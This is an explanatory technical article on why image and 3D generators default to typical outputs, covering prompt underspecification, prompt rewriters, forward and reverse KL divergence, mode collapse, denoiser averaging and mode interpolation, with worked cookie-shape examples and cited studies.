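# Why image and 3D generators fall back on typical outputs: mode-seeking, averaging and default bias

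## How an image generator fills in what a prompt leaves out

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A text-to-3D generator turns a prompt into an object that a viewer can rotate. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). No prompt describes a picture completely, so the generator has to supply the rest, and it tends to supply much the same thing each time. Its default is the attribute value, composition or style that it supplies most often when the prompt leaves the choice open.

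The prompt "a cookie on a table" specifies two objects and where one of them is. It leaves out the cookie's shape, size, colour and texture, and whether someone has taken a bite. The table could be oak, steel or plastic, with or without a plate, a glass of milk or a tablecloth. The prompt also leaves out the light source, camera angle, distance and depth of focus, and whether the picture is a photograph, a watercolour or a cartoon. It doesn't specify a country, although "cookie" means different things in different countries. A few of these details can stay vague in a picture, for instance behind a blurred background, but most have to be definite, such as the shape of a visible cookie.

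Linguists call a description underspecified when it leaves details open, and Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) brought the term to image generation in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. In this position paper, they argue that any description of reasonable length must omit most of what a scene contains. Some omitted details are objects that an event implies, such as the tool in "a monkey cutting a cake". Others depend on place. For example, "a man counting money in a car" doesn't specify what the banknotes look like or which side the steering wheel is on. A description can also omit style, lens and viewpoint, which are properties of the picture rather than the scene. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fill all these gaps from correlations in their training data, including stereotypes, but did not measure whether they do.

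People also differ in which unspecified details they care about. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed users several images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" and asked what they wanted varied. One user wanted different laptops and camera angles, another different activities, and a third a different mix of ethnicities.

### From words to a picture

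Most current generators have the same two main parts, which Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) outline in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Prompts with related meanings get similar lists, so "cookie" is closer to "biscuit" than to "bicycle". A second, usually much larger network then produces an image that matches those numbers.

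In a diffusion model, that second network removes noise. To train it, developers take a very large set of captioned pictures and add random noise to each one, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to make the picture unrecognisable. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption's embeddings and estimates the noise that was added. The training procedure then adjusts the network slightly to reduce any error in the estimate.

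Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from random noise that looks like television static. Given the prompt, the network estimates which part of the static is noise, and the program removes a fraction of it. It then repeats this on the result, typically for tens of steps. Rough masses of light and dark emerge early, and details such as crumbs and wood grain appear later. To save computation, most systems work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and expand it to full size at the end.

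Flow models, such as FLUX.2 from the German company Black Forest Labs, are closely related to diffusion models. Their network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which each point of the noisy image should move to turn it into a real one. The route from noise to picture is straighter than in classical diffusion, so the model can need fewer steps. Autoregressive models, a third family that includes Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word.

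When a prompt asks for a cookie without specifying its shape, the shape emerges during denoising from the starting noise, the embedding of "cookie" and whatever the network learned from its training pictures. The network has no separate step that detects the missing shape and selects one. Abdoli and colleagues point out that none of these designs explicitly represents even a simple stated requirement such as "exactly four objects"; everything passes through a continuous, learned mapping from embeddings to pixels.

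One prompt can yield many pictures because the starting noise can vary. A number called the seed determines this noise, so repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same image, while a new seed gives a new one. Over many seeds, some kinds of picture appear often and others hardly ever. The possible images and their probabilities make up the conditional distribution, written *p*(image | prompt), where the vertical bar means "given".

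Nobody can write out such a distribution over whole images, but it is possible to count one attribute at a time. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, use the expression

*P*(*V* = *v* | *A* = *a*, *C* = *c*)

for the probability that attribute *a* of concept *c* takes the value *v*. With "cookie" as the concept and "shape" as the attribute, it gives the share of cookie pictures that show a round one, a square one, a star and so on. In one case that they report, 98% of the cookies were round.

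The training data also have a conditional distribution, which is often confused with the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 training pictures captioned "cookie" show a round one. A model that draws round cookies 90% of the time has reproduced its data, including their skew. If it draws them 99% of the time, its output is less varied than the distribution it was meant to reproduce, which is mode collapse. A model that draws a round cookie when the prompt says "a square cookie" has a different fault, called an override, because it shows the default despite an explicit request for something else. One picture of a round cookie is weak evidence for any of these. Stronger evidence requires counts over many images and, for mode collapse, a comparison with the training data.

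### Gaps that close before the image model starts

In many products, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually into something longer, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. OpenAI's developer documentation states that the language model in charge of the conversation "will automatically revise your prompt". In its example, the request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf" leaves unclear which animal is wearing the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter. It also describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which was in the request.

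Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a manual page for the company's Imagen 3 and 4 models, describes a similar tool that is on by default. Its example is a request for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The page prints two rewritten versions. Both include a crisp white shirt and a bow tie, although "formal clothes" could also have meant a kimono or a ball gown. Both also specify dramatic light and a background of blue, green and yellow. Two samples from a manual can't establish how often this happens, but they show how a default can arise in the text, before denoising begins.

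Developers differ on how much a rewriter should add. The report on one open model, *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), describes its rewriter as a translator rather than an enhancer, meant to work out what the user meant and resolve ambiguities without expanding the prompt indiscriminately. *Lens* (2026), another model report, prints the instruction that its rewriter receives. The rewriter may not change any object, attribute or relation that the user described, and it should leave a detailed prompt almost as it is. It may add "reasonable visual details" where they help to make the image concrete, so it can choose nearly everything in the picture when the prompt is as short as "a cookie on a table".

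For anyone who studies defaults, rewriting means that a product's output combines two distributions. If *u* is the user's prompt and *r* a rewritten one, then

*p*(image | *u*) = Σ *q*(*r* | *u*) · *p*(image | *r*),

where *q* is the probability that the language model produces the rewrite *r*, and the sum runs over all possible rewrites. If nearly every rewrite contains the word "round", the cookies will be round however varied the image model is. A rewriter that mentions a star in one version and a square in the next will widen the range instead. Tests on a finished product therefore measure both parts together, while tests on an open model without a rewriter isolate the image model.

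### Four kinds of prompt

Underspecification is one of several ways in which a prompt can fail to produce the expected picture, and the others need separate treatment.

The prompt "a cookie" has one relevant meaning, but it is underspecified because a picture of any cookie satisfies it. Hutchinson and colleagues propose two policies for responding to such prompts. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, so "a boss" might become a stick figure or someone seen from behind. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that covers the possible readings, which for "a boss" means a range of people. They consider the second policy more workable, though they leave open how to measure diversity and which possibilities the set should include. Using several seeds would produce much of such a set if the generator's conditional distribution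 is broad, but near-copies if it is narrow.

"A bat" can mean the flying mammal or the wooden club, but a picture showing both fits neither meaning. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a leading model of 2022, nevertheless produced such pictures. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts around words with two meanings and generated 12 images for each. About 80% of the images showed both meanings. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of the 12 images contained both the animal and a baseball bat.

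The prompts were designed to provoke the effect, so that figure does not describe ordinary use. When Rassin and colleagues entered the words on their own, only "bass" and "date" produced images showing two senses. The other words produced a default sense, such as the cooling device for "fan". The second sense also appeared when the context suggested it, so "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a spectator and an appliance in all 12 images. More specific wording removed the problem, and "a fruit bat" over a stadium produced only the animal. The researchers could not establish whether the text encoder or the image network caused the fault. DALL-E 2 has since been retired, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* gave the date as 12 May 2026.

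Later models mostly show one sense at a time, at least when the prompt is only the ambiguous word. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) gave 171 such words to 11 open models and generated 50 images per word with each model. Human raters judged about 95% of the images free of doubling. The remaining 5% can't be compared directly with the 80% from 2022, because most of the 2022 prompts contained context chosen to bring out the second sense, and the word alone rarely caused doubling even then. An image that shows only one sense may also show the wrong one. "Stitch" frequently produced the cartoon character, and "bat" often produced Batman. CogView 4 had the least doubling, at least partly because some of its images showed none of the word's senses.

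Kaskov and colleagues also tested whether rewriting prompts would help. With one of the models, PixArt-Alpha, expanding the bare word into a full prompt lowered the doubling rate only from 5.54% to 5.03% by human judgement. Rewriting helped much more when the rewriter had information that the image model lacked. Many systems translate foreign prompts into English first, which can make a clear word ambiguous. For example, the Russian *svidanie*, a romantic meeting, becomes "date", which is also a fruit. In a small test with 17 such English words, half of the images showed a meaning the Russian user had not intended. When a language model expanded the prompt in Russian before translation, the share fell to 22%.

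An image generator has to return an image even when the prompt is a word unknown to the model. "Pagpag", Tagalog for a dish made from leftover food scavenged from garbage dumps, is such a word for some models. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, may respond to it with a painting of a woman whose face is behind a cloud.

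"A car-shaped mailbox" is clear and uses only common words, but it asks for something unusual. Abdoli and colleagues gave four commercial systems a long prompt for one, and two of them, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0, drew a generic mailbox on wheels even though the prompt specified the car shape.

By contrast, many different pictures would fit "a cookie on a table", but the generator returns mostly similar ones. The range could have narrowed because of the training pictures and their captions, what the network learned from them, the settings that control how closely each denoising step follows the prompt, later training towards images that people prefer, or a prompt rewriter that had already added the word "round".

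## The average, the most likely answer and a random draw

When a prompt leaves a cookie's shape open, a program could average all the shapes, always return the most common one, or pick one at random, with common shapes picked more often. Statisticians call these the mean, the mode and a sample. Which one is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose 80% of cookies are round, coded as +1, and 20% are square, coded as −1. The mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is neither shape. It is still the best answer if the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. The penalty for answering 0.6 is 0.4² = 0.16 when the cookie is round and 1.6² = 2.56 when it is square, or 0.64 on average. The penalty for answering "round" is 0 when the cookie is round and 2² = 4 when it is square, or 0.8 on average.

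The mode is the best answer if answers are either right or wrong and all errors count the same. Suppose 80% of users have a round cookie in mind and the other 20% all have the same other shape in mind. A program that always answers "round" matches a random user's wish 80% of the time. A program that picks between the two shapes at random, in those same proportions, matches it 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

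Random draws are best when the goal concerns many answers together. Suppose a thousand pictures should show the same mix of shapes as a thousand real cookies. Always choosing the mode gives a thousand round cookies, while random draws give about 800 round ones. The matching penalty applies to probabilities rather than to single answers. If the model gives "round" the probability *q*, its penalty for each cookie is −ln of the probability it gave to that cookie's shape, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average penalty, −0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), is lowest at *q* = 0.8. It is infinite at *q* = 1, because the model then gives zero probability to square cookies, which occur 20% of the time.

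### When the default is the best guess

A generator that returns one picture for "a cookie" therefore matches what the user wants 80% of the time if it always returns a round one, compared with 68% if it draws at random. Round may be an even safer guess when the prompt leaves the shape out, because users who want a square cookie have a reason to type "square". This is a good argument for defaults, but it assumes that users want each shape as often as it appears in the pictures, and that every mismatch is equally bad.

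It also fails once the user sees several pictures. If a user wants a square cookie, four random draws have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of including one, while four modal answers never do. Across all users, four random draws include the right shape 92% of the time, compared with 80% for four round cookies. Even two random draws include it 84% of the time. Deliberately showing one round and one square cookie would suit everybody, and is roughly the policy Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out".

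### Two directions of mismatch

A real model rarely reproduces its target exactly, so training needs a measure of the mismatch. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common one, and it has two directions. With *p* for the data's distribution and *q* for the model's,

forward KL: *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

reverse KL: *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)]

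The sum runs over all possible outputs *x*. Both quantities are zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each output by how often it occurs in the data, and reverse KL by how often the model produces it.

If 20% of the cookies in the data are square and a model draws only round ones, the forward KL term for square cookies is 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0), which is infinite. In reverse KL, the term for square cookies has weight zero, so the total is just the round-cookie term, ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, uses this term-by-term comparison to explain why forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking.

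Another model draws both shapes in the right ratio, but 10% of its cookies are a half-round, half-square shape that never occurs in the data. Its forward KL is only 0.11, while its reverse KL is infinite. Forward KL penalizes omissions more heavily than implausible outputs, while reverse KL penalizes implausible outputs more heavily.

Many generative models minimise forward KL because they learn by maximum likelihood, which means making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) explains why the two are equivalent. Forward KL equals Σ *p* ln *p* − Σ *p* ln *q*, and the first sum depends only on the data. Training can therefore lower the divergence only by raising the second sum, the average log-probability the model gives the data, which is the same as lowering the average −ln penalty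 from the cookie example.

Reverse KL does penalize omissions, since the missing probability has to go somewhere else. If the model leaves out a share *w* of the data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the penalty is −ln(1 − *w*). That is 0.69 for half of the data, 0.22 for a fifth and 0.01 for a hundredth, so the penalty for dropping a rare kind is very small.

*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that forward KL guarantees variety. If the divergence is δ, no output's probability is wrong by more than √(δ/2). But the same bound holds for reverse KL, so a reverse KL close to zero also rules out losing a large peak. The choice of direction therefore matters most for small peaks and for models that cannot get close to their target.

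### One bell curve for two peaks

The standard illustration uses a model that is too simple for its data. Half of the data come from a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, each with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian whose centre and width can be freely adjusted.

Minimising forward KL means minimising ½ ln(2πσ²) + E[(*x* − μ)²] / 2σ², where μ and σ² are the model's mean and variance and E is the average over the data. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the data's mean and variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 3² = 10, where 1 is the variance within each peak and 3 is the distance from each peak to the centre. The fitted curve is therefore highest at 0, where there are hardly any data. About 25% of its draws fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2% of the data.

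*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) calls this "mean matching" and notes that it has been suggested as a possible reason why models trained with forward KL produce images with poor fidelity.

If the Gaussian sits on the right-hand peak, with mean 3 and variance 1, the reverse KL is about ln 2. That peak holds half of the data, so *p* is about half of *q* wherever the model places probability, and ln(*q*/*p*) is about ln 2 throughout.

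| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) analyses a similar case and reports that the best fit under forward KL is typically a local maximum or saddle point of reverse KL, so a small perturbation moves the optimiser away from it. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) plots the loss for much narrower peaks at −3 and 3, where reverse KL is also strongly mode-seeking.

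If the right-hand peak holds 80% of the data and the left-hand peak 20%, the forward fit moves to a mean of 1.8, still between the peaks. A reverse fit has a divergence of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on the heavier peak and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on the lighter one, so the heavier peak is better.

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves the general rule that, when peaks do not overlap, the loss is the misfit to the chosen peak minus the logarithm of that peak's weight. A model therefore does not always settle on the most common kind of output. In this example, a model that fits the lighter peak perfectly would stay there if its misfit to the heavier peak were more than ln 4, or 1.39.

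An optimiser can also get stuck on the lighter peak when both are equally easy to fit. Training moves the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Around the lighter peak, the extra loss of 1.61 is almost constant, so it barely pushes the model towards the heavier peak. To get there without changing width, the model would have to cross the gap, where the loss rises to about 2.9 halfway. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows for mixtures of Gaussians that when a model already matches one peak, the pull of the others depends on how much the peaks overlap. When the peaks are well separated, where the model ends up depends largely on where it starts.

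These results depend on the model being too simple. A model that could form two peaks would bring both forward and reverse KL to zero by reproducing the data. Reverse KL has still become a common explanation for narrow output in fast image and video models and in text-to-3D generation. *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation* (Do and Hua, 2025) blames it for limited diversity in 3D results. However, *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues, 2025) found in two-dimensional tests that the usual 3D method does not settle on the true peaks.

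Mode-covering training doesn't always preserve variety either, because it covers only what the current training data contain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves that if further training with forward KL uses examples from only some of the peaks, the best solution gives the other peaks no probability. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reverse KL changes only the outputs that a language model produces during training, so it can move one peak towards a new target and leave older ones alone. A model that learns from new examples with forward KL has to take probability from other outputs, often ones it had already learned to produce.

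### The most likely image is not a typical image

The single most likely image can differ greatly from a typical one, even though each of its details has the most common value. Suppose a cookie picture has 100 independent details, each with a default value that occurs 80% of the time. The most likely combination has all 100 defaults, but it would turn up only about once in 5 billion random draws. A typical picture has around 80 defaults and 20 departures from them.

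A diffusion model's starting noise is a real example. Each number in it comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so the most likely pattern is a blank field of zeros, but in practice every draw looks like static.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the most likely images in trained diffusion models. They ran ordinary generation up to a chosen noise level, then steered the remaining steps towards higher probability density. Steering produced blurry pictures when it started at a low noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level and blank images at a high level. The training sets, which included photographs of faces and churches, contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, they compared 512 pairs of images at each noise level, and each steered image was more likely than its ordinary counterpart.

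Detail seems to make an image improbable. When Karczewski and colleagues blurred real photographs of faces, the likelihood the model assigned them always rose, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by compressed file size. There are far more possible sharp photographs, each with different pores and hairs, than smooth ones, so the probability of a sharp photograph is divided among many more images.

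A crisp, polished cookie is therefore not the mode in this strict sense. A mode-seeking generator may concentrate on a few kinds of picture, such as round cookies on oak tables, without producing the most probable arrangement of pixels. Counting attributes can detect that concentration, but ranking single images by likelihood may miss it.

### Collapse in adversarial networks

The term "mode collapse" became familiar through generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN trains a generator to turn random noise into images that fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generator reproduces the data's distribution. They also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator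 that trains too long against an outdated discriminator turns too many different noise inputs into the same output.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete mode collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. A GAN might produce several pictures with the same colours, or several views of the same dog. Many researchers blamed the divergence that GANs minimise, which behaves somewhat like reverse KL. Goodfellow gave two reasons to doubt this. Others had adapted GANs to minimise forward KL, and these still produced only a few modes. GANs also often covered fewer modes than they had the capacity for, whereas reverse KL favours covering as many as the model can represent.

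The tutorial suggests that the problem comes from training the two networks against each other. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator does best by turning every noise input into the one image that the discriminator rates most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another. In a two-dimensional example that the tutorial reproduces, the generator cycled through the peaks of the data one at a time and never covered them all at once. Standard diffusion training does not set two networks against each other, so this explanation does not apply to the defaults of diffusion models.

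### When output counts as collapsed

Output counts as collapsed only if it is less varied than the distribution it should match. That distribution is usually the set of training pictures that fit the prompt, but for a fast model trained to imitate a slower one, it is the slower model's output.

The Vendi score, a common measure of variety, allows such comparisons. It estimates how many equally common and entirely different kinds of item would be as varied as the set being measured. If round and square count as entirely different, the 80/20 mix scores 1.65. A model that draws 99% round cookies scores 1.06 and has collapsed, unless its data were also 99% round. A model that draws equal numbers of each scores 2. It has not collapsed, because its output is more varied than its data, but it has not reproduced the data's proportions either. In *Imaginative Generative AI*, Farnia, Goli and Gohari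 (2026) call the data's level of variety the "Entropy Wall". They treat restoring lost variety below that level and adding new variety beyond it as separate aims.

A fair comparison also needs enough images. Four random draws from the 80/20 mix are all round 41% of the time, so four round cookies are weak evidence of mode-seeking. The two sets should also be the same size, because the Vendi score tends to rise as a set grows.

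Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) made this comparison in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, using matched sizes of up to 20,000 images from three standard collections, ImageNet, the face collection FFHQ and the captioned photographs of MS-COCO. At every size, the pretrained models they tested produced images that were less varied than the real ones. The models included GANs and diffusion models, so the shortfall is not limited to adversarial training.

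Part of the cause may be the limited size of training sets. A finite set tends to be less varied than the population it comes from, and a model that imitates the set can be less varied too. When the researchers trained a GAN called StyleGAN-XL on 100,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 ImageNet pictures, its output became markedly more varied as the set grew, and a diffusion model trained on faces showed a similar trend. The variety scores depend on the network used to measure similarity between images, and they cover whole collections rather than single prompts. They show that collapse occurs, but not how much it contributes to any single output, such as a round cookie.

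## Averaging in denoising, and where it survives

Diffusion networks are trained with a squared penalty, so their best prediction is the mean. If 80% of cookies are round (+1) and 20% are square (−1), the mean is 0.6. Early in a run, the network predicts roughly the average of its data. The finished picture is not an average, though the squared penalty seems to support the popular claim that image generators output the average of their data.

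### What the network learns to predict

A noisy training picture is *x* = *x*₀ + σε, where *x*₀ is the clean picture, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the noise level. Karras, Aittala and colleagues write the objective in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) as the average squared distance between the network's estimate *D* and the clean picture. Estimating the noise is equivalent, because subtracting it from the noisy picture gives the clean one.

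No network can always find the right clean picture, since many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. Let *m* be the average of all these candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given *x*. Then, for any estimate *D*,

E[(*x*₀ − *D*)² | *x*] = E[(*x*₀ − *m*)² | *x*] + (*m* − *D*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so the error is lowest when *D* = *m*. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls this average the optimal denoiser and notes that no other solution is as good. If the network also receives a prompt, the average covers only pictures that fit both the prompt and the noisy picture.

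For the cookies, the odds of round against square start at 4 to 1, and a noisy value *x* multiplies them by exp(2*x*/σ²). If the noise level σ is 0.5, a noisy value of 0 leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and the prediction is 0.6. At +0.5 the odds rise to 218 to 1 and the prediction is 0.99. At −0.5 the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of square and the prediction is −0.86, which is less extreme than 0.99 because square cookies are rarer.

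| Noise level σ | Prediction at *x* = −0.5 | Prediction at *x* = 0 | Prediction at *x* = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

At high noise, the prediction is close to the overall average for any noisy value. As the noise falls, the prediction moves to one shape or the other. It stays at 0.6 for a noisy value of exactly 0, but such ambiguous values become rare. At a noise level of 0.5, only about 2% of noisy cookies get a prediction between −0.5 and 0.5.

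Karras and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for real photographs from CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern. The more noise they added, the closer the prediction came to the mean of the whole collection.

### Why the finished picture is not an average

A sampler moves only part of the way towards each prediction before it runs the network again. If a value happens to lie on the round side, the network predicts one further to that side. The next step moves the value in that direction, and the following prediction is more definite. The same happens on the square side, so small differences in the starting noise grow into different shapes.

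With a single number and no noise added along the way, two paths can't cross, so the lowest 20% of starting values end as square cookies and the other 80% as round ones. Karras and colleagues show that, in general, exact predictions and sufficiently small steps produce pictures distributed like the data, so a long series of averages yields a random draw.

The popular claim therefore fails for a well-trained model that takes many steps. A literal average of cookie photographs would be a brownish blur, but people usually complain that generators keep producing the same sharp cookie. People who call such output "average" may mean typical or conventional, which is a fair description. But averaging in the denoiser doesn't explain why the output is so typical, because an ideal sampler would still draw a square cookie 20% of the time.

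### When a picture commits to one alternative

Researchers call the point at which a path settles on one alternative its speciation time. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes two definitions. The first is the time when a single path's final class is settled. The second is the time when the distribution of all noisy pictures first has more than one peak, a change physicists describe as symmetry breaking.

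The second definition has an exact answer for the cookies. If half of them were square, the single peak would split in two at a noise level of 1. Khilar (2026) calculates in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* that with an 80/20 mix, the single peak drifts towards the common shape. A separate peak for the rare shape appears only later in the run, when the noise variance falls to 0.45, a noise level of about 0.67. The rare shape still gets its full 20% if the predictions are exact.

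Khilar spread the difference between the two kinds over 256 numbers rather than one. Evidence from many pixels adds up, so the second peak appears at a noise level 16 times as high, about 10.7. This helps explain why a choice that affects much of the picture, such as its layout, settles while the noise is still strong, much earlier than a small detail such as a crumb.

To measure when a real model commits to an outcome, Khilar paused 320 runs of Nvidia's EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, at 12 noise levels and restarted each paused picture 12 times with fresh noise. Khilar counted a choice as settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome at that noise level and all lower ones. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at a median noise level of 2.4, and the exact class at 1.1, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

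The EDM model drew some classes too often and others too rarely. When Khilar reweighted the real photographs to the same class proportions, their class splits matched the model's about as closely as two halves of the real data matched each other, apart from a small shift in timing. An older model, DDPM, had a larger skew, with frogs in 19% of its pictures but only 10% of the data. It also committed to a class about 20% too late. In a good model, then, committing to a class seems to add little distortion of its own. But the test covers only the choice of class, so it would not detect a model that always draws frogs in the same style.

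In text-to-image models, the prompt can also be changed partway through a run. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started with prompts such as "a realistic photo of a person" and later switched to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checked whether the person in the finished picture was old. The study covered about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt early to have an effect. Age and gender could enter around the middle, and accessories could enter later still. In Stable Diffusion XL, switching with 41% of the run left still added the accessory half of the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow model, needed 53% of the run left for the same success rate.

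Unusual combinations required an earlier prompt switch than common ones. For example, a switch to hospital scrubs had to come sooner for a person in a street than for a person in a hospital. By the time of the switch, the first prompt has already shaped part of the picture, which makes some attribute values easier to reach than others. This experiment measures when a new instruction stops working, which may not be exactly when a choice that the prompt left open is settled.

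Layout settles especially early. *CAST* (2026) decoded the prediction at every step and measured how well it matched the prompt. The match levelled off about 11% of the way through a run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, when the main layout was already visible.

To test directly which steps matter, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, generated pictures in groups of six with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, varying only the noise added at one of the ten steps within each group. Varying the noise at either of the first two steps changed whether the picture contained the right objects, in the right number, far more often than varying it at steps 4 to 7. *DifFRACT* (2026) gives an example for style in FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs only four steps. Suppressing the model's internal feature for "watercolor" in the early steps removed the style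 from a painting of a cat, but suppressing it in the late steps made no visible difference.

Averaging does affect the result in these first steps. The prediction is still a blend of many possible pictures, but *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that it already contains the layout and dominant colours of the final picture, even when the input is pure noise. If an imperfect network or guidance towards the prompt shifts the blend towards one possible picture, later steps can do little to bring back the others.

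### Too few steps

A sampler that takes very few steps can output something close to the average. In this example, if it starts at a noise level of 80, as EDM does, and removes all the noise in one step, its output is its first prediction, which lies between 0.58 and 0.62 for nearly every seed. If it stops once on the way, at a noise level of 1, 57% of its outputs are still blurred, lying more than 0.1 away from both shapes. The square is the rarer shape, and only 10% of outputs fall on its side of zero, instead of 20%.

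Real samplers can also distort proportions this way, although the number of steps is only part of the cause. Khilar found that EDM's class frequencies were off by about 17% on average with 256 steps of a method that adds fresh noise, and by 13% with 512 steps. EDM's standard method, which adds no fresh noise and corrects each step, was off by about 10% with only 18 steps.

Developers retrain fast commercial-style models specifically for short runs, so users don't see this kind of blur from them. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke et al., 2026) shows sets of pictures from two such models, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell]. The cats in a set are nearly identical, but each picture is clear, so the lack of variety must have another explanation. Text-to-3D methods often skip the sampling loop, and over-smooth objects are more common there.

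### Images between the peaks

Averaging can also survive a long denoising run if the network is too smooth. In the cookie example, the ideal prediction rises from −0.9 to 0.9 over a range of noisy values about 2.9σ² wide, where σ is the noise level. This range is 0.74 wide at σ = 0.5, but only 0.03 wide at σ = 0.1. Neural networks have trouble learning such a sudden jump and tend to replace it with a gentler slope. Some noisy cookies then get an in-between prediction when almost no noise is left, so they end up between the shapes.

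Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) called this "mode interpolation" in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a model on numbers from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples. A small share fell in the gaps between the curves, where there was no training data. When they replaced the network with the exact formula, no samples fell there. In-between samples became rarer with more training data, wider gaps and more sampling steps.

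Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on simple drawings in which no shape appeared twice, yet about 5% of the drawings it generated repeated a shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with extra or missing fingers. The researchers attribute both faults to mode interpolation, but the evidence is weaker than for the bell curves, because no exact formula exists for hands and a six-fingered hand isn't a pixel-by-pixel average of two normal ones. They suggest that the blending happens in the network's internal representation.

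Later work supports the link with smoothness. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) made a network smoother by restricting its weights or giving it less data, and it produced more in-between samples. They then added a training penalty on smoothness. In one model, the share of generated playing cards with errors fell from 22% to 2%. The share of illegal chess positions fell only from 71% to 56%, so smoothness may not be the only cause, or the penalty may not remove enough of it.

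Removing in-between images can reduce variety. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) sharpens the choice during sampling instead of training. Bhosale and colleagues compared its published ImageNet results with their own. A slightly larger share of the dynamic-guidance pictures looked realistic (0.75 against 0.68), but they covered much less of the variety in the real photographs (0.23 against 0.51).

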